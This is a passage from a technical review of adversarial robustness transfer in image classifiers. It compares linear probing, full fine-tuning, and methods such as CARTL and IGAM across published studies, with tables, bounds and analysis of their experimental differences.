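With Swin on Caltech-256, linear probing has 3.3% lower clean accuracy and 10.9% higher robust accuracy than full fine-tuning (all differences here are relative). On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 8.4% lower and its robust accuracy is 36.9% lower. A developer could therefore train with both methods on clean images, which takes little compute, and use the gap in clean accuracy to guess whether adversarial linear probing will beat adversarial full fine-tuning.

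The 0.896 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the plotted points are not independent and come from only five datasets. Hua and colleagues paired every linear-probing run with every full fine-tuning run on the same dataset, so five runs of one and six of the other on CIFAR-10 became 30 points.

One of the five datasets is Stanford Dogs, where adversarial linear probing reaches 45.5% robust accuracy and adversarial full fine-tuning reaches 24.8%. This 83% relative gain is far larger than on any other dataset, so it could strongly influence the correlation. Stanford Dogs is also a poor test of transfer because Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues downloaded its images from ImageNet (*Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*). The backbone has probably seen many of them in pretraining, possibly including test images, which favours linear probing because it keeps the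 backbone's features fixed.

### Why did another study find linear probing worst?

Nern, Georgi and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. They compared linear probing, full fine-tuning, and linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. With a robust WRN-50-2 from ImageNet, linear probing had the lowest clean and robust accuracy on all three new datasets. With a robust network from CIFAR-100, it had the lowest clean accuracy but the highest robust accuracy. The cells again give clean / robust accuracy, under 20 steps of PGD in ℓ∞:

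| Pretraining data and attack | New dataset | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
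| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |

The training objective can't explain the disagreement with Hua and colleagues, since both groups minimized ordinary cross-entropy on clean images. Their attacks and data, however, differ a great deal.

Full fine-tuning probably looks so much better here because the attack was only 1/255, an eighth as strong as the one Hua and colleagues used. A network can lose most of its robustness and still withstand an attack that weak. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, where the attack was 8/255, full fine-tuning left only 3.9% on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% on Intel Image.

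But linear probing does very badly on the enlarged small images, even though a weak attack should help it too. On CIFAR-10, the linear heads of Hua and colleagues kept about 20% robust accuracy at 8/255, more than the 15.8% that Nern and colleagues measured at the weaker 1/255. The difference probably comes from where the attacker can make changes.

Both groups enlarged the CIFAR images to suit an ImageNet backbone. Hua and colleagues built the enlargement into the network, so their attacks could change only the 3,072 colour values of the original image. Nern and colleagues appear to have attacked the enlarged image, which has 196,608 values at 256 × 256. An attacker who can change the enlarged image can add fine patterns in areas that enlargement has made nearly uniform. Nern and colleagues chose the smaller budget of 1/255 for ImageNet because of these areas.

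Robust accuracy rose when Nern and colleagues enlarged the images only to 128 × 128, which supports this explanation. At 64 × 64, linear probing keeps an even larger share of its accuracy under attack, with 64% clean and 48% robust accuracy. They did not repeat full fine-tuning at these sizes, so it is unclear whether linear probing would have overtaken it.

Intel Image consists of photographs of 150 × 150 pixels, which need much less enlargement. The ImageNet backbone gives almost the same robust accuracy with all three methods on this dataset, because the attack is too weak to separate them. Linear probing keeps a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy than full fine-tuning (94% against 91%).

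Shorter fine-tuning may also have contributed. Nern and colleagues trained for 10 epochs, whereas Hua and colleagues trained for 20 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Caltech-256, with a different optimizer. Less training normally leaves the backbone closer to its robust starting point, but we can't isolate this effect because the two studies used different architectures.

Hua and colleagues' set-up is more realistic for most applications, because an attacker usually submits an image before the system resizes it. Their comparison is also more relevant to attacks strong enough to threaten a robust network. Nern and colleagues' experiments are still useful because they show that a frozen robust backbone can be fragile on unfamiliar inputs, even against tiny changes.

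Training the head before fine-tuning the whole network does not reliably preserve more robustness than full fine-tuning alone. In transfer from ImageNet, the two-step method was 6 points more robust on CIFAR-10 and 10 points more robust on Fashion-MNIST. In transfer from CIFAR-100, it was slightly less robust on both but nearly 20 points more robust on Intel Image. Some of its gains could come from shorter training, because it used only half as many epochs of full fine-tuning.

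### Full fine-tuning under a very weak attack

More evidence that attack strength matters comes from Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*. They fully fine-tuned a standard and a robust ResNet-18 on clean images and attacked both with ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞, presumably half a step on the 0–255 scale. These are their clean / robust accuracies:

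| Dataset | Standard backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 89.8 / 15.7 | 86.0 / 75.4 |
| NICO (objects in varied settings) | 94.3 / 28.3 | 92.3 / 83.9 |
| Flowers | 92.0 / 27.9 | 86.2 / 78.0 |
| Cars | 81.3 / 18.6 | 61.9 / 45.5 |
| Food | 78.9 / 22.3 | 70.5 / 44.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 / 1.3 | 95.8 / 66.1 |
| Alphabet (noisy letters) | 99.9 / 2.9 | 99.9 / 99.3 |

Robust pretraining raises average robust accuracy from 17% to 70%, so full fine-tuning doesn't erase all of the robustness. The loss in clean accuracy ranges from zero on CIFAR-10 to 19 points on Cars.

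Across the three studies, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after full fine-tuning is 66% at a perturbation budget of 0.5/255, 38% at 1/255, and between 1% and 10% at 8/255. The networks and training settings differ, so these numbers don't form a proper curve. Still, they make it fairly clear that the same kind of backbone can remain robust at small budgets after full fine-tuning but lose its robustness at larger ones.

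### How robustness changes during training

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) measured robustness as often as every 50 training steps. It started from a standard ViT-B, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with 21,843 classes, and attacked it at only 1/255. The curves therefore don't show how quickly a robust backbone loses the robustness it gained from adversarial pretraining.

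On Caltech-256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps with full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters and bias tuning. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Part of the rise is unavoidable, because a network with a randomly initialized head has to start classifying images correctly before it can do so under attack. Li and colleagues attribute the later fall to the network learning predictive but fragile features of the new dataset.

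Robust accuracy fell most sharply on Caltech-256 and the bird and dog datasets, during roughly the last ten points of improvement in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it stayed fairly stable over the last two points of improvement. Stopping training early might therefore preserve some robustness with a modest loss of clean accuracy, at least on the harder datasets.

Li and colleagues also scored each method by the area under the curve of its best combinations of clean and robust accuracy, where larger is better. Linear probing scored 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on Caltech-256, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 for bias tuning. These linear probes used a frozen standard backbone, whose features were never very robust, so the results need not contradict Hua and colleagues. Repeating the experiment with a robust backbone, which Li and colleagues leave to future work, would be much more informative.

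### Learning rate

A smaller learning rate should keep the weights closer to their robust starting point, but none of these studies isolates how it affects robustness to attack when fine-tuning a robust backbone. The closest evidence concerns natural corruptions. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* fully fine-tuned ImageNet models that had been trained to withstand corruptions, using several learning rates with the same amount of compute.

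Smaller learning rates reduced the percentage drop in performance on corrupted images, but they also lowered clean performance. In object detection, they lowered performance on corrupted images too, so the percentage drop shrank only because clean performance fell by a larger proportion. Longer training might have helped, since a small learning rate can leave training unfinished.

Linear probing avoids the problem by not updating the backbone, and it seems safer for natural corruptions as well. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), a pretrained network averaged 56.0% accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption. After full fine-tuning on seven variants of ImageNet, this average ranged from 51.3% to 57.4% and was lower than before in five cases. After linear probing on four of the same variants, it ranged from 54.5% to 56.2%.

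### Which layers change

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi and colleagues divided robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks into 17 blocks and retrained progressively more of them on clean images from the same dataset, starting from the output. They tested each network with 20-step PGD at 8/255. Retraining only the last blocks kept robust accuracy at about its original level, 45.8% for CIFAR-10 and 22.8% for CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy dropped suddenly when they retrained more blocks.

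This result probably overstates the danger of ordinary fine-tuning, because the paper reset each block to random weights before retraining it. But the paper also tested transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 without resetting the backbone, training the head first and then all the weights, with almost no penalty for changing the features. Robust accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 17.7% for linear probing, and clean accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 72.1%.

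Adding new layers on top of a frozen backbone harms robustness much less than changing the backbone itself. Shafahi and colleagues put up to five hidden layers, each with 2,048 neurons, between a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 and the CIFAR-100 output. Five layers add about 21 million weights, all trained on clean images, yet the network remained robust. Bias tuning changes far fewer weights, but they are inside the backbone, and Hua and colleagues found that it removed nearly all the robust accuracy on Caltech-256.

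When Shafahi and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD, even a standard backbone appeared to gain robustness from extra layers, reaching 6.6% with five of them. They had to switch to an attack whose loss doesn't flatten out when the network is very confident. Under that attack, the standard backbone fell back to zero, while the robust backbone kept its robustness.

### Distance from ImageNet

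Frozen features usually keep more robustness when the new task is close to the pretraining task. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by splitting CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes. A linear head on a backbone adversarially trained on one set reached 25.2% robust accuracy on the same classes and 15.9% on the other set. Clean accuracy fell from 65.0% to 58.5%, far too little to explain the drop in robust accuracy. Both sets had the same resolution and image style, so a change of classes is enough to reduce robustness considerably.

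The ImageNet results mostly agree. Linearly probed models keep a larger share of their accuracy under attack on Caltech-256 than on CIFAR-10, and on Intel Image than on Fashion-MNIST. These datasets differ in resolution, which also has a large effect.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard backbones tend to lose a larger share of their accuracy under attack when the new dataset is farther from ImageNet, as measured on the backbone's features. Distance alone doesn't explain the results for their robust backbone, which kept nearly all its accuracy on Alphabet, whose noisy letters look nothing like ImageNet photographs, but only 63% of its accuracy on Food. Telling 26 letters apart is easy, so the classes are probably far enough apart for a weak attack to fail.

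## Why does a frozen robust backbone pass robustness to a linear head?

A linear head computes each class score as a weighted sum of the backbone's features. If an attacker can barely change the features, the scores barely change either, whatever task the head has learned. Linear probing on clean images can therefore produce a classifier that resists attack. This argument guarantees robustness for images whose features lie far enough from the boundaries between classes. In real networks, many images outside this guarantee also resist attack.

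### Feature movement and the gap between scores

Write g(x) for the features of an image x, and w_j and b_j for the head's weights and constant term for class j. The score of class j is then w_j·g(x) + b_j. Suppose that class y has the highest score. The prediction stays the same as long as the gap between the scores of y and every other class j remains positive. A change δ to the image alters this gap by

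$$(w_y-w_j)\cdot\big(g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. If no allowed change moves the features by more than s, the gap can therefore shrink by at most s times the length of the weight difference. The prediction is safe if

$$f_y(x)-f_j(x) \;>\; s\,\|w_y-w_j\|_2 \quad\text{for every } j\ne y.$$

If the gap is 2.0, the weight difference has length 1.5 and s = 1.0, an attacker can reduce the gap by at most 1.5, so at least 0.5 remains and the prediction is safe. If fine-tuning the backbone then raises s to 2.0 without changing the gap or the head's weights, the bound on the reduction rises to 3.0, and the prediction is no longer guaranteed to be safe. It might still survive, because the attacker may not be able to move the features in the most harmful direction.

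Dividing the gap by the length of the weight difference gives the distance from the image's features to the boundary between the two classes, which is 1.33 in this example. Multiplying all the head's weights by ten makes the gap ten times larger but doesn't change this distance, so it adds no protection.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the head learned its weights, so it also holds for a head trained only on clean images. Reducing the feature movement or increasing the distance to the boundary improves the guarantee. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches on speech models with frozen backbones. Training the backbones to keep their features stable cut the movement by more than 80% and raised robust accuracy by an average of 46.4 points. Increasing the head's distances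 with clean data alone raised robust accuracy by another 4.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

### Nern and colleagues' theorem

In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern and colleagues prove the safety condition above for heads without constant terms, with ≥ in place of >. They also prove a bound on how much an attack can raise the loss. It rests on these assumptions:

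- The network is f(x) = Wg(x), where W is the head's weight matrix.
- The loss changes by at most C₁ times the change in the scores, measured in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.
- The loss stays between 0 and C₂ for all scores the network can produce.
- The n test images are independent draws from the new task's distribution.

Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}-\mathcal{L} \;\le\; C_1\,L_\alpha(W)\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}} .$$

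Here 𝓛 is the expected loss on clean images, and 𝓛_adv is the expected loss under the worst allowed attack, whose size can be measured in any norm. The factor L_α(W) depends on the norm used for the scores. It is the length of the longest row of W for ℓ∞, the sum of the row lengths for ℓ1, and the norm of the whole matrix for ℓ2.

The last term accounts for the error in estimating an average from a finite sample. With C₂ = 10, ρ = 0.05 and 10,000 images, it is only 0.14. The proof treats the network as fixed, so these images should not be the ones used to train the head. For the average loss on one particular set of images, the last term is not needed, the images need not be independent, and the loss need not be bounded.

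The theorem covers softmax cross-entropy, with C₁ = 2 in the ℓ∞ norm, as well as the logistic, hinge, Huber and quantile losses. For regression, the paper's "mean squared error" is the unsquared distance between prediction and target, which has C₁ = 1 in the ℓ2 norm. The usual squared error meets the condition only if the outputs are bounded, and then with a different constant.

The average feature movement in the bound is the adversarial sensitivity score:

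$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 .$$

Calculating the score requires only unlabelled images from the new task, so a developer can do it before training a head. Scores from different backbones are not directly comparable, because multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten changes the score without changing any prediction. Nern and colleagues had to estimate the largest movement with PGD, which can miss it. Their measured scores may therefore be too low, so a safety check based on them is not a strict guarantee.

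### How tight is the bound?

Nern and colleagues checked both results on the linear heads from their comparison with full fine-tuning, again with ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and 1/255 for the ImageNet one. The bounds below are twice the product of the score and the longest row of W, as the theorem gives for cross-entropy:

| Pretraining → new task | Sensitivity score | Bound on rise in loss | Actual rise | Images meeting the safety condition | Robust accuracy |
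|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 8.6 | 0.74 | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 19 | 0.80 | 10.1% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 1.05 | 6.5 | 0.47 | 26.3% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 60 | 4.14 | 0.1% | 15.8% |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 213 | 9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet → Intel Image | 2.75 | 7.7 | 0.14 | 56.2% | 85.3% |

The bound always holds, but it is 12 to 55 times larger than the actual rise in loss. Assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3, so even a bound of 8.6 doesn't rule out complete failure.

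The safety condition is more useful. Every image that met it resisted the attack. In the best case, transfer from ImageNet to Intel Image, about two thirds of the robust images met it. About a third did for CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, and almost none did for ImageNet to CIFAR-10.

Both results are loose because Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the worst case, in which the features move exactly along the difference between two classes' weights. The features can also move in hundreds or thousands of other directions. In addition, the attack that moves the features furthest is usually not the one that most harms the head's prediction.

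### Does the score predict robustness on a new task?

The sensitivity score separates cases where robustness transfers very well from those where it transfers very badly. The ImageNet backbone scores 1.27 on ImageNet itself and 2.75 on Intel Image, where the linear head keeps 94% of its clean accuracy under attack. The scores are far higher on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where the heads keep 17% and 0%, respectively.

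Smaller differences in the score are a less reliable guide to robustness. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, Fashion-MNIST has twice the score of CIFAR-10, yet its head keeps a larger share of its accuracy under attack (67% against 60%). The score can also miss the effect of image size. Linear probing on CIFAR-10 was much more robust when Nern and colleagues enlarged the images only to 128 × 128, but the ImageNet backbone's score barely reflected this, falling from 15.7 to 12.7.

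A test with natural corruptions is more encouraging, because the score reflected a difference in robustness that clean accuracy did not. Nern and colleagues added noise or zoom blur to CIFAR-100 images and trained new heads on the CIFAR-100 backbone. At the highest severity, clean accuracy was nearly the same (63.6% for noise and 63.9% for blur), but blur had a higher score (1.20 against 0.95) and lower accuracy under adversarial attack (35.5% against 40.9%).

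A score many times higher on the new images than on the pretraining images is a good reason to distrust linear probing. But a developer who has labels can train a head and attack it directly, which takes little compute and is much more reliable.

### What the bound leaves out

Low sensitivity doesn't make features useful. A backbone that gives every image the same features has a sensitivity score of zero but can't classify anything. Mousavi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. One variant of their training reduced feature movement by 93%, compared with 82% for their main method, but lowered clean accuracy by 20.8 points. Robust accuracy rose by only 13.5 points, compared with 43.8 for the main method.

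The score also does not account for the head. If two bird species have nearly the same features, a head needs large weights to produce a clear gap between their class scores. With a gap of 2.0 and a weight difference of 6.0, the features are only 0.33 from the decision boundary, so even a fairly stable backbone may not protect the prediction.

Nern and colleagues recommend penalizing large weights in the linear head. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the length of the longest row of the weight matrix W from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss under attack from 0.74 to 0.46. The smaller rise in loss is weak evidence that the classifier is more robust, because shrinking all the weights equally can reduce it without changing any prediction.

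Finally, the score describes the backbone before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can raise or lower it. Full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised the CIFAR-100 backbone's score from 0.98 to 8.93, which fits the near-total loss of robustness reported earlier. On Fashion-MNIST, fine-tuning lowered the ImageNet backbone's score from 53.2 to 9.0. Nern and colleagues found no clear relationship between the score before transfer and robustness after full fine-tuning. They suggest that a high score may instead indicate when fine-tuning is necessary.

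The argument also takes s as given and doesn't explain why pretraining on ImageNet should keep it small on other images. Adversarial training penalizes feature movements that change ImageNet predictions. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and the gaps between 1,000 class scores depend on at most 999 directions among them. Movement in the other directions, at least 1,049 of them, isn't penalized unless it also disturbs the predictions, and a new head can use those directions.

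Other theory gives conditions under which robustness transfers. *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2024) bounds the excess adversarial loss on an unseen task when simple predictors on the same features work for both the source tasks and the new one. *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer* (2023) proves that, with less shared structure, robustness is hard to transfer between data distributions in domain adaptation.

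### Transformers that learn from examples in the input

Some transformers can learn in context, meaning that they learn a new task from labelled examples in their input without changing their weights. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, showed in a simple model that adversarial pretraining can make such transformers robust on new tasks, even when all the examples are clean.

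The transformer has one attention layer, without the usual softmax. It receives clean labelled examples and one unlabelled query, and the attacker may change each value in the query by up to ε. Each pretraining task has two classes, one strong feature that reveals the label, and many weak features that correlate with it slightly. New tasks may have several strong features of typical size α, many weak ones of size β and some irrelevant ones.

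After standard pretraining, the transformer gives all the query's features the same weight. After adversarial pretraining, it weights each feature roughly by its strength in the examples. With m strong and k weak features, and ignoring constant factors and irrelevant features, the attack has to reach about

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{standard}}\approx\frac{m\alpha+k\beta}{m+k},\qquad \varepsilon_{\mathrm{adversarial}}\approx\frac{m\alpha^2+k\beta^2}{m\alpha+k\beta}$$

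to change the prediction. For one strong feature of 160/255 and 100 weak ones of 8/255, that is 9.5/255 after standard pretraining and 33/255 after adversarial pretraining. Against attacks about as large as the weak features, the standard model becomes vulnerable at roughly 20 weak features per strong one, and the adversarial model at roughly 400.

The robustness lowers clean accuracy when the strong features sometimes mislead and the weak ones are reliable, because the transformer makes little use of the weak ones. The robust transformer also needs more examples to match the standard model's clean accuracy. If the attack in pretraining is too strong, the best weights are all zero and the transformer learns nothing.

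Kumano and colleagues also tested the model on pairs of classes from small image datasets. On MNIST, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by four points and raised robust accuracy from 21% to 34%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

In the same analysis, clean fine-tuning preserves this transformer's robustness when it updates only the value matrix, but destroys it when it updates only the matrix that compares the query with the examples. This resembles the results for image backbones, where the choice of weights to update matters more than their number.

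*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves a stronger result for transformers with several layers. Each task has two normally distributed classes with opposite means. All tasks share an underlying mean and covariance, but with a random rotation for each task, so the transformer has to find the useful directions from the examples. The attacker's ℓ2 budget is smaller than the length of the mean.

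With enough layers, the adversarially pretrained transformer approaches the lowest error under attack that any classifier could achieve, even one that knew the task's exact distribution. The excess error shrinks at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N,$$

where T is the number of pretraining tasks and N is the number of examples in the input. A standard transformer stays a fixed distance from this optimum even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless all the directions that carry the signal have the same variance.

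In a simulation with 100 features, 1,000 pretraining tasks and 1,000 examples, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 45.1% to 77.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.0%. Kumano also proves that when the number of features d is large and the attack nearly cancels the signal, standard prediction gets close to its own optimum with one example, but robust prediction needs a number of examples proportional to √d.

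Kumano's tests on real images used six-layer transformers with softmax attention. Each task was to distinguish two classes absent from pretraining, with 50 clean examples of each. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. The transformers received each image as a summary of up to 512 numbers, and the attacker changed those numbers instead of the pixels.

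This setting still differs greatly from an ImageNet backbone with a new head. The pretraining and test classes came from the same dataset, so the experiments don't cover transfer from ImageNet photographs to another kind of image. The mechanism also differs, because adversarial pretraining trains these transformers to turn clean examples into a robust classifier. An ImageNet backbone supplies only the features, and ordinary training then fits the head without adversarial examples.

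## Can robustness be kept without adversarial training on the new task?

Some robustness can be kept without adversarial training on the new task. Careful fine-tuning on clean images can keep more robustness than ordinary full fine-tuning and give higher clean accuracy than linear probing. The most convincing method, CARTL, reached 91% clean and 29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reaches about 87% and 46%. Methods that report better results rely on doubtful tests, need a teacher that is already robust on the new task, or assume an attacker who can't see the finished network.

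### The cost of adversarial fine-tuning

The main reason to avoid adversarial fine-tuning is compute, which rises roughly in proportion to the number of attack steps. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, measured training as about seven times slower with seven steps. The slowdown can be much larger for linear probing. Without random augmentation, a developer can compute the frozen backbone's features for each clean image once and store them, but an attack has to run the backbone again at every step.

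Scarce data is another reason to skip adversarial training on the new task. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi and colleagues started from a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 and compared training a linear head on clean images with adversarial fine-tuning using three attack steps, both on subsets of CIFAR-100. With very few images per class, the linear head had higher clean and robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy, but the linear head still had higher clean accuracy.

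On the full datasets, the clean head is much less robust than a ResNet-50 trained adversarially on the same data. Under 20 steps of PGD at 5/255 in ℓ∞, it reached 22.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15.2% on CIFAR-100, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50s reached 53.1% and 29.5%.

### Keeping the features close to the robust original

To stop full fine-tuning on clean images from destroying the robustness, Shafahi and colleagues tried learning without forgetting, a technique for training a network on new tasks without losing old abilities. They added a penalty for moving the features away from those of the original robust backbone:

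$$\min_{w,\theta}\; L\big(z(x,\theta),\,y,\,w\big) + \lambda_d\,\big\| z(x,\theta) - z(x,\theta_0) \big\|_2 .$$

z(x, θ) stands for the features of image x, θ₀ for the original backbone weights and w for the head. Training updates only the head for the first 10,000 steps, then all weights except those in the normalisation layers for the next 10,000. Every image is clean, and the original features are read from storage, so the penalty adds little compute.

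Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, later reran the method with a slightly deeper network and a 100-step attack instead of a 20-step one. Both groups transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and attacked at 8/255 in ℓ∞. Each cell gives clean / robust accuracy, in per cent:

| Penalty weight λ_d | Original experiment | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 86.2 / 4.7 | 89.9 / 0.2 |
| 0.005 | 79.4 / 17.6 | 84.9 / 8.6 |
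| 0.01 | 77.7 / 17.6 | 81.5 / 16.7 |
| 0.1 | 73.4 / 18.6 | 74.9 / 17.6 |
| Frozen backbone | 72.1 / 17.7 | |

In the original experiment, a penalty weight of 0.005 raised clean accuracy seven points above the frozen backbone's without reducing robustness. Raising clean accuracy further reduced robustness, and almost none remained near 90% clean accuracy. The result was similar for transfer between two halves of CIFAR-100, where the penalty raised clean accuracy from 58.5% to 63.3% with the same robust accuracy.

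One weakness is that the penalty only compares features on clean images and doesn't measure how far an attack can move them. A backbone can therefore match the original's features on every training image and still be more sensitive to small changes to those images.

### Restricting the layers that change

Chen and colleagues froze the early layers and retrained only the last few blocks of the network. This worked better than the feature penalty, even without further precautions. As they retrained more blocks, robust accuracy first rose, because the network classified more images correctly before any attack, and then fell as the retraining reached earlier layers.

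Their method, CARTL, adds two measures. The first belongs to pretraining. Alongside the adversarial training loss, it penalizes the distance between the features of a clean image x and its attacked version x̃ at the layer where the frozen part will end:

$$L_{\mathrm{AT}} + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt d}\,\big\| f_{\mathrm{frozen}}(x) - f_{\mathrm{frozen}}(\tilde x) \big\|_2 ,$$

where d is the number of features. The second measure applies during fine-tuning, which uses only clean images. It rescales the weight matrix W of each retrained layer to

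$$W_* = \beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}, \qquad 0<\beta\le 1 .$$

The largest singular value σ(W) is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch an input, so with β = 1 no retrained matrix can amplify a change in the features. CARTL also averages the two branches of each residual block instead of adding them. These measures don't guarantee that the whole network is stable, because the normalisation layers between the matrices can still amplify changes.

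The results for CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, again as clean / robust accuracy at 8/255, separate the two measures:

| Blocks retrained | Plain fine-tuning | With rescaled weights | With both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.2 / 25.2 | 83.7 / 26.3 | 85.5 / 28.5 |
| 6 | 86.9 / 25.4 | 86.9 / 28.0 | 87.8 / 30.9 |
| 8 | 90.8 / 18.5 | 90.9 / 30.0 | 91.3 / 29.3 |

Chen and colleagues report a gain of about 28 points in robust accuracy over the feature penalty, but they measure it at about 90% clean accuracy, where the penalty has already failed. The gain over plain fine-tuning of the same eight blocks is 11 points, all of it from rescaling the weights. A developer can use rescaling with any published robust backbone, whereas the pretraining measure requires whoever trains the backbone to know in advance which layers users will freeze.

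CARTL also beat plain fine-tuning in four other transfers, with no real loss of clean accuracy. From CIFAR-100 to GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, robust accuracy rose from 30.3% to 47.3%. In three transfers to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it rose by 5 to 10 points.

Freezing the normalisation layers is even simpler, and the figures for plain fine-tuning above already include it. In transfer from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, freezing these layers' scale and shift parameters throughout the network, and their running statistics in the frozen part, raised robust accuracy from 3.9% to 11.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. On GTSRB, the same step lowered clean accuracy by four points.

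All of these backbones came from small-image datasets. There seems to be no published test of CARTL on a robust ImageNet backbone.

### Imitating a robust teacher's input gradients

The methods so far reuse the backbone's weights, so the new network must have the same architecture. Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, used the robust network as a teacher for a different one. Their method, IGAM, transfers the input gradient, which is the gradient of the loss that PGD follows. This gradient often looks like the object in the image when the network is robust, rather than the noise seen in standard networks.

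1. Give the robust teacher a new head and train the head on clean images of the new task.
2. For every clean training image, compute the input gradients of the teacher (J_t) and of the student (J_s).
3. Train a small third network, the discriminator D, to tell the two kinds of gradient apart.
4. Train the student to classify the images, to fool the discriminator and to match the teacher's gradient directly.

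The student minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(J_t) + \log(1-D(J_s))\big] + \lambda_{\mathrm{diff}}\,\|J_s-J_t\|_2^2 .$$

One pass through the data took 347 seconds with IGAM and 815 seconds with seven-step adversarial training. IGAM is a little more than twice as fast, but it saves much less time than clean training does.

These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The teacher trained on Tiny-ImageNet takes 64 × 64 images, so the CIFAR images had to be enlarged or padded for it.

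| Network | Clean | One step | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 | PGD, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet backbone, clean linear head | 77.2 | 37.7 | 33.9 | 24.9 | 22.5 |
| Student, enlarged images | 88.7 | 54.0 | 52.5 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| Student, randomly padded images | 88.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Student, learned enlargement | 93.2 | 65.0 | 58.8 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
| Student of an MNIST teacher | 93.6 | 67.8 | 63.6 | 43.5 | |
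| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

The student with enlarged images nearly matches adversarial training in robust accuracy and slightly exceeds it in clean accuracy. This would be the best result in this section if it held up, but several figures in the table suggest that PGD missed some adversarial perturbations.

With learned enlargement, robust accuracy falls from 58.8% to 18.7% as the attack gets more steps, and is still falling at 100 steps. With random padding, one step lowers accuracy more than 100 steps of PGD, although the longer attack should be at least as strong. The MNIST result is the strangest, because a linear head on the robust MNIST backbone has 33.4% clean accuracy and 0.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the student can hardly have inherited its 43.5% from that backbone. Matching gradients may smooth the student's loss in a way that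 improves robustness regardless of the teacher, or it may only make the loss harder for PGD to maximize.

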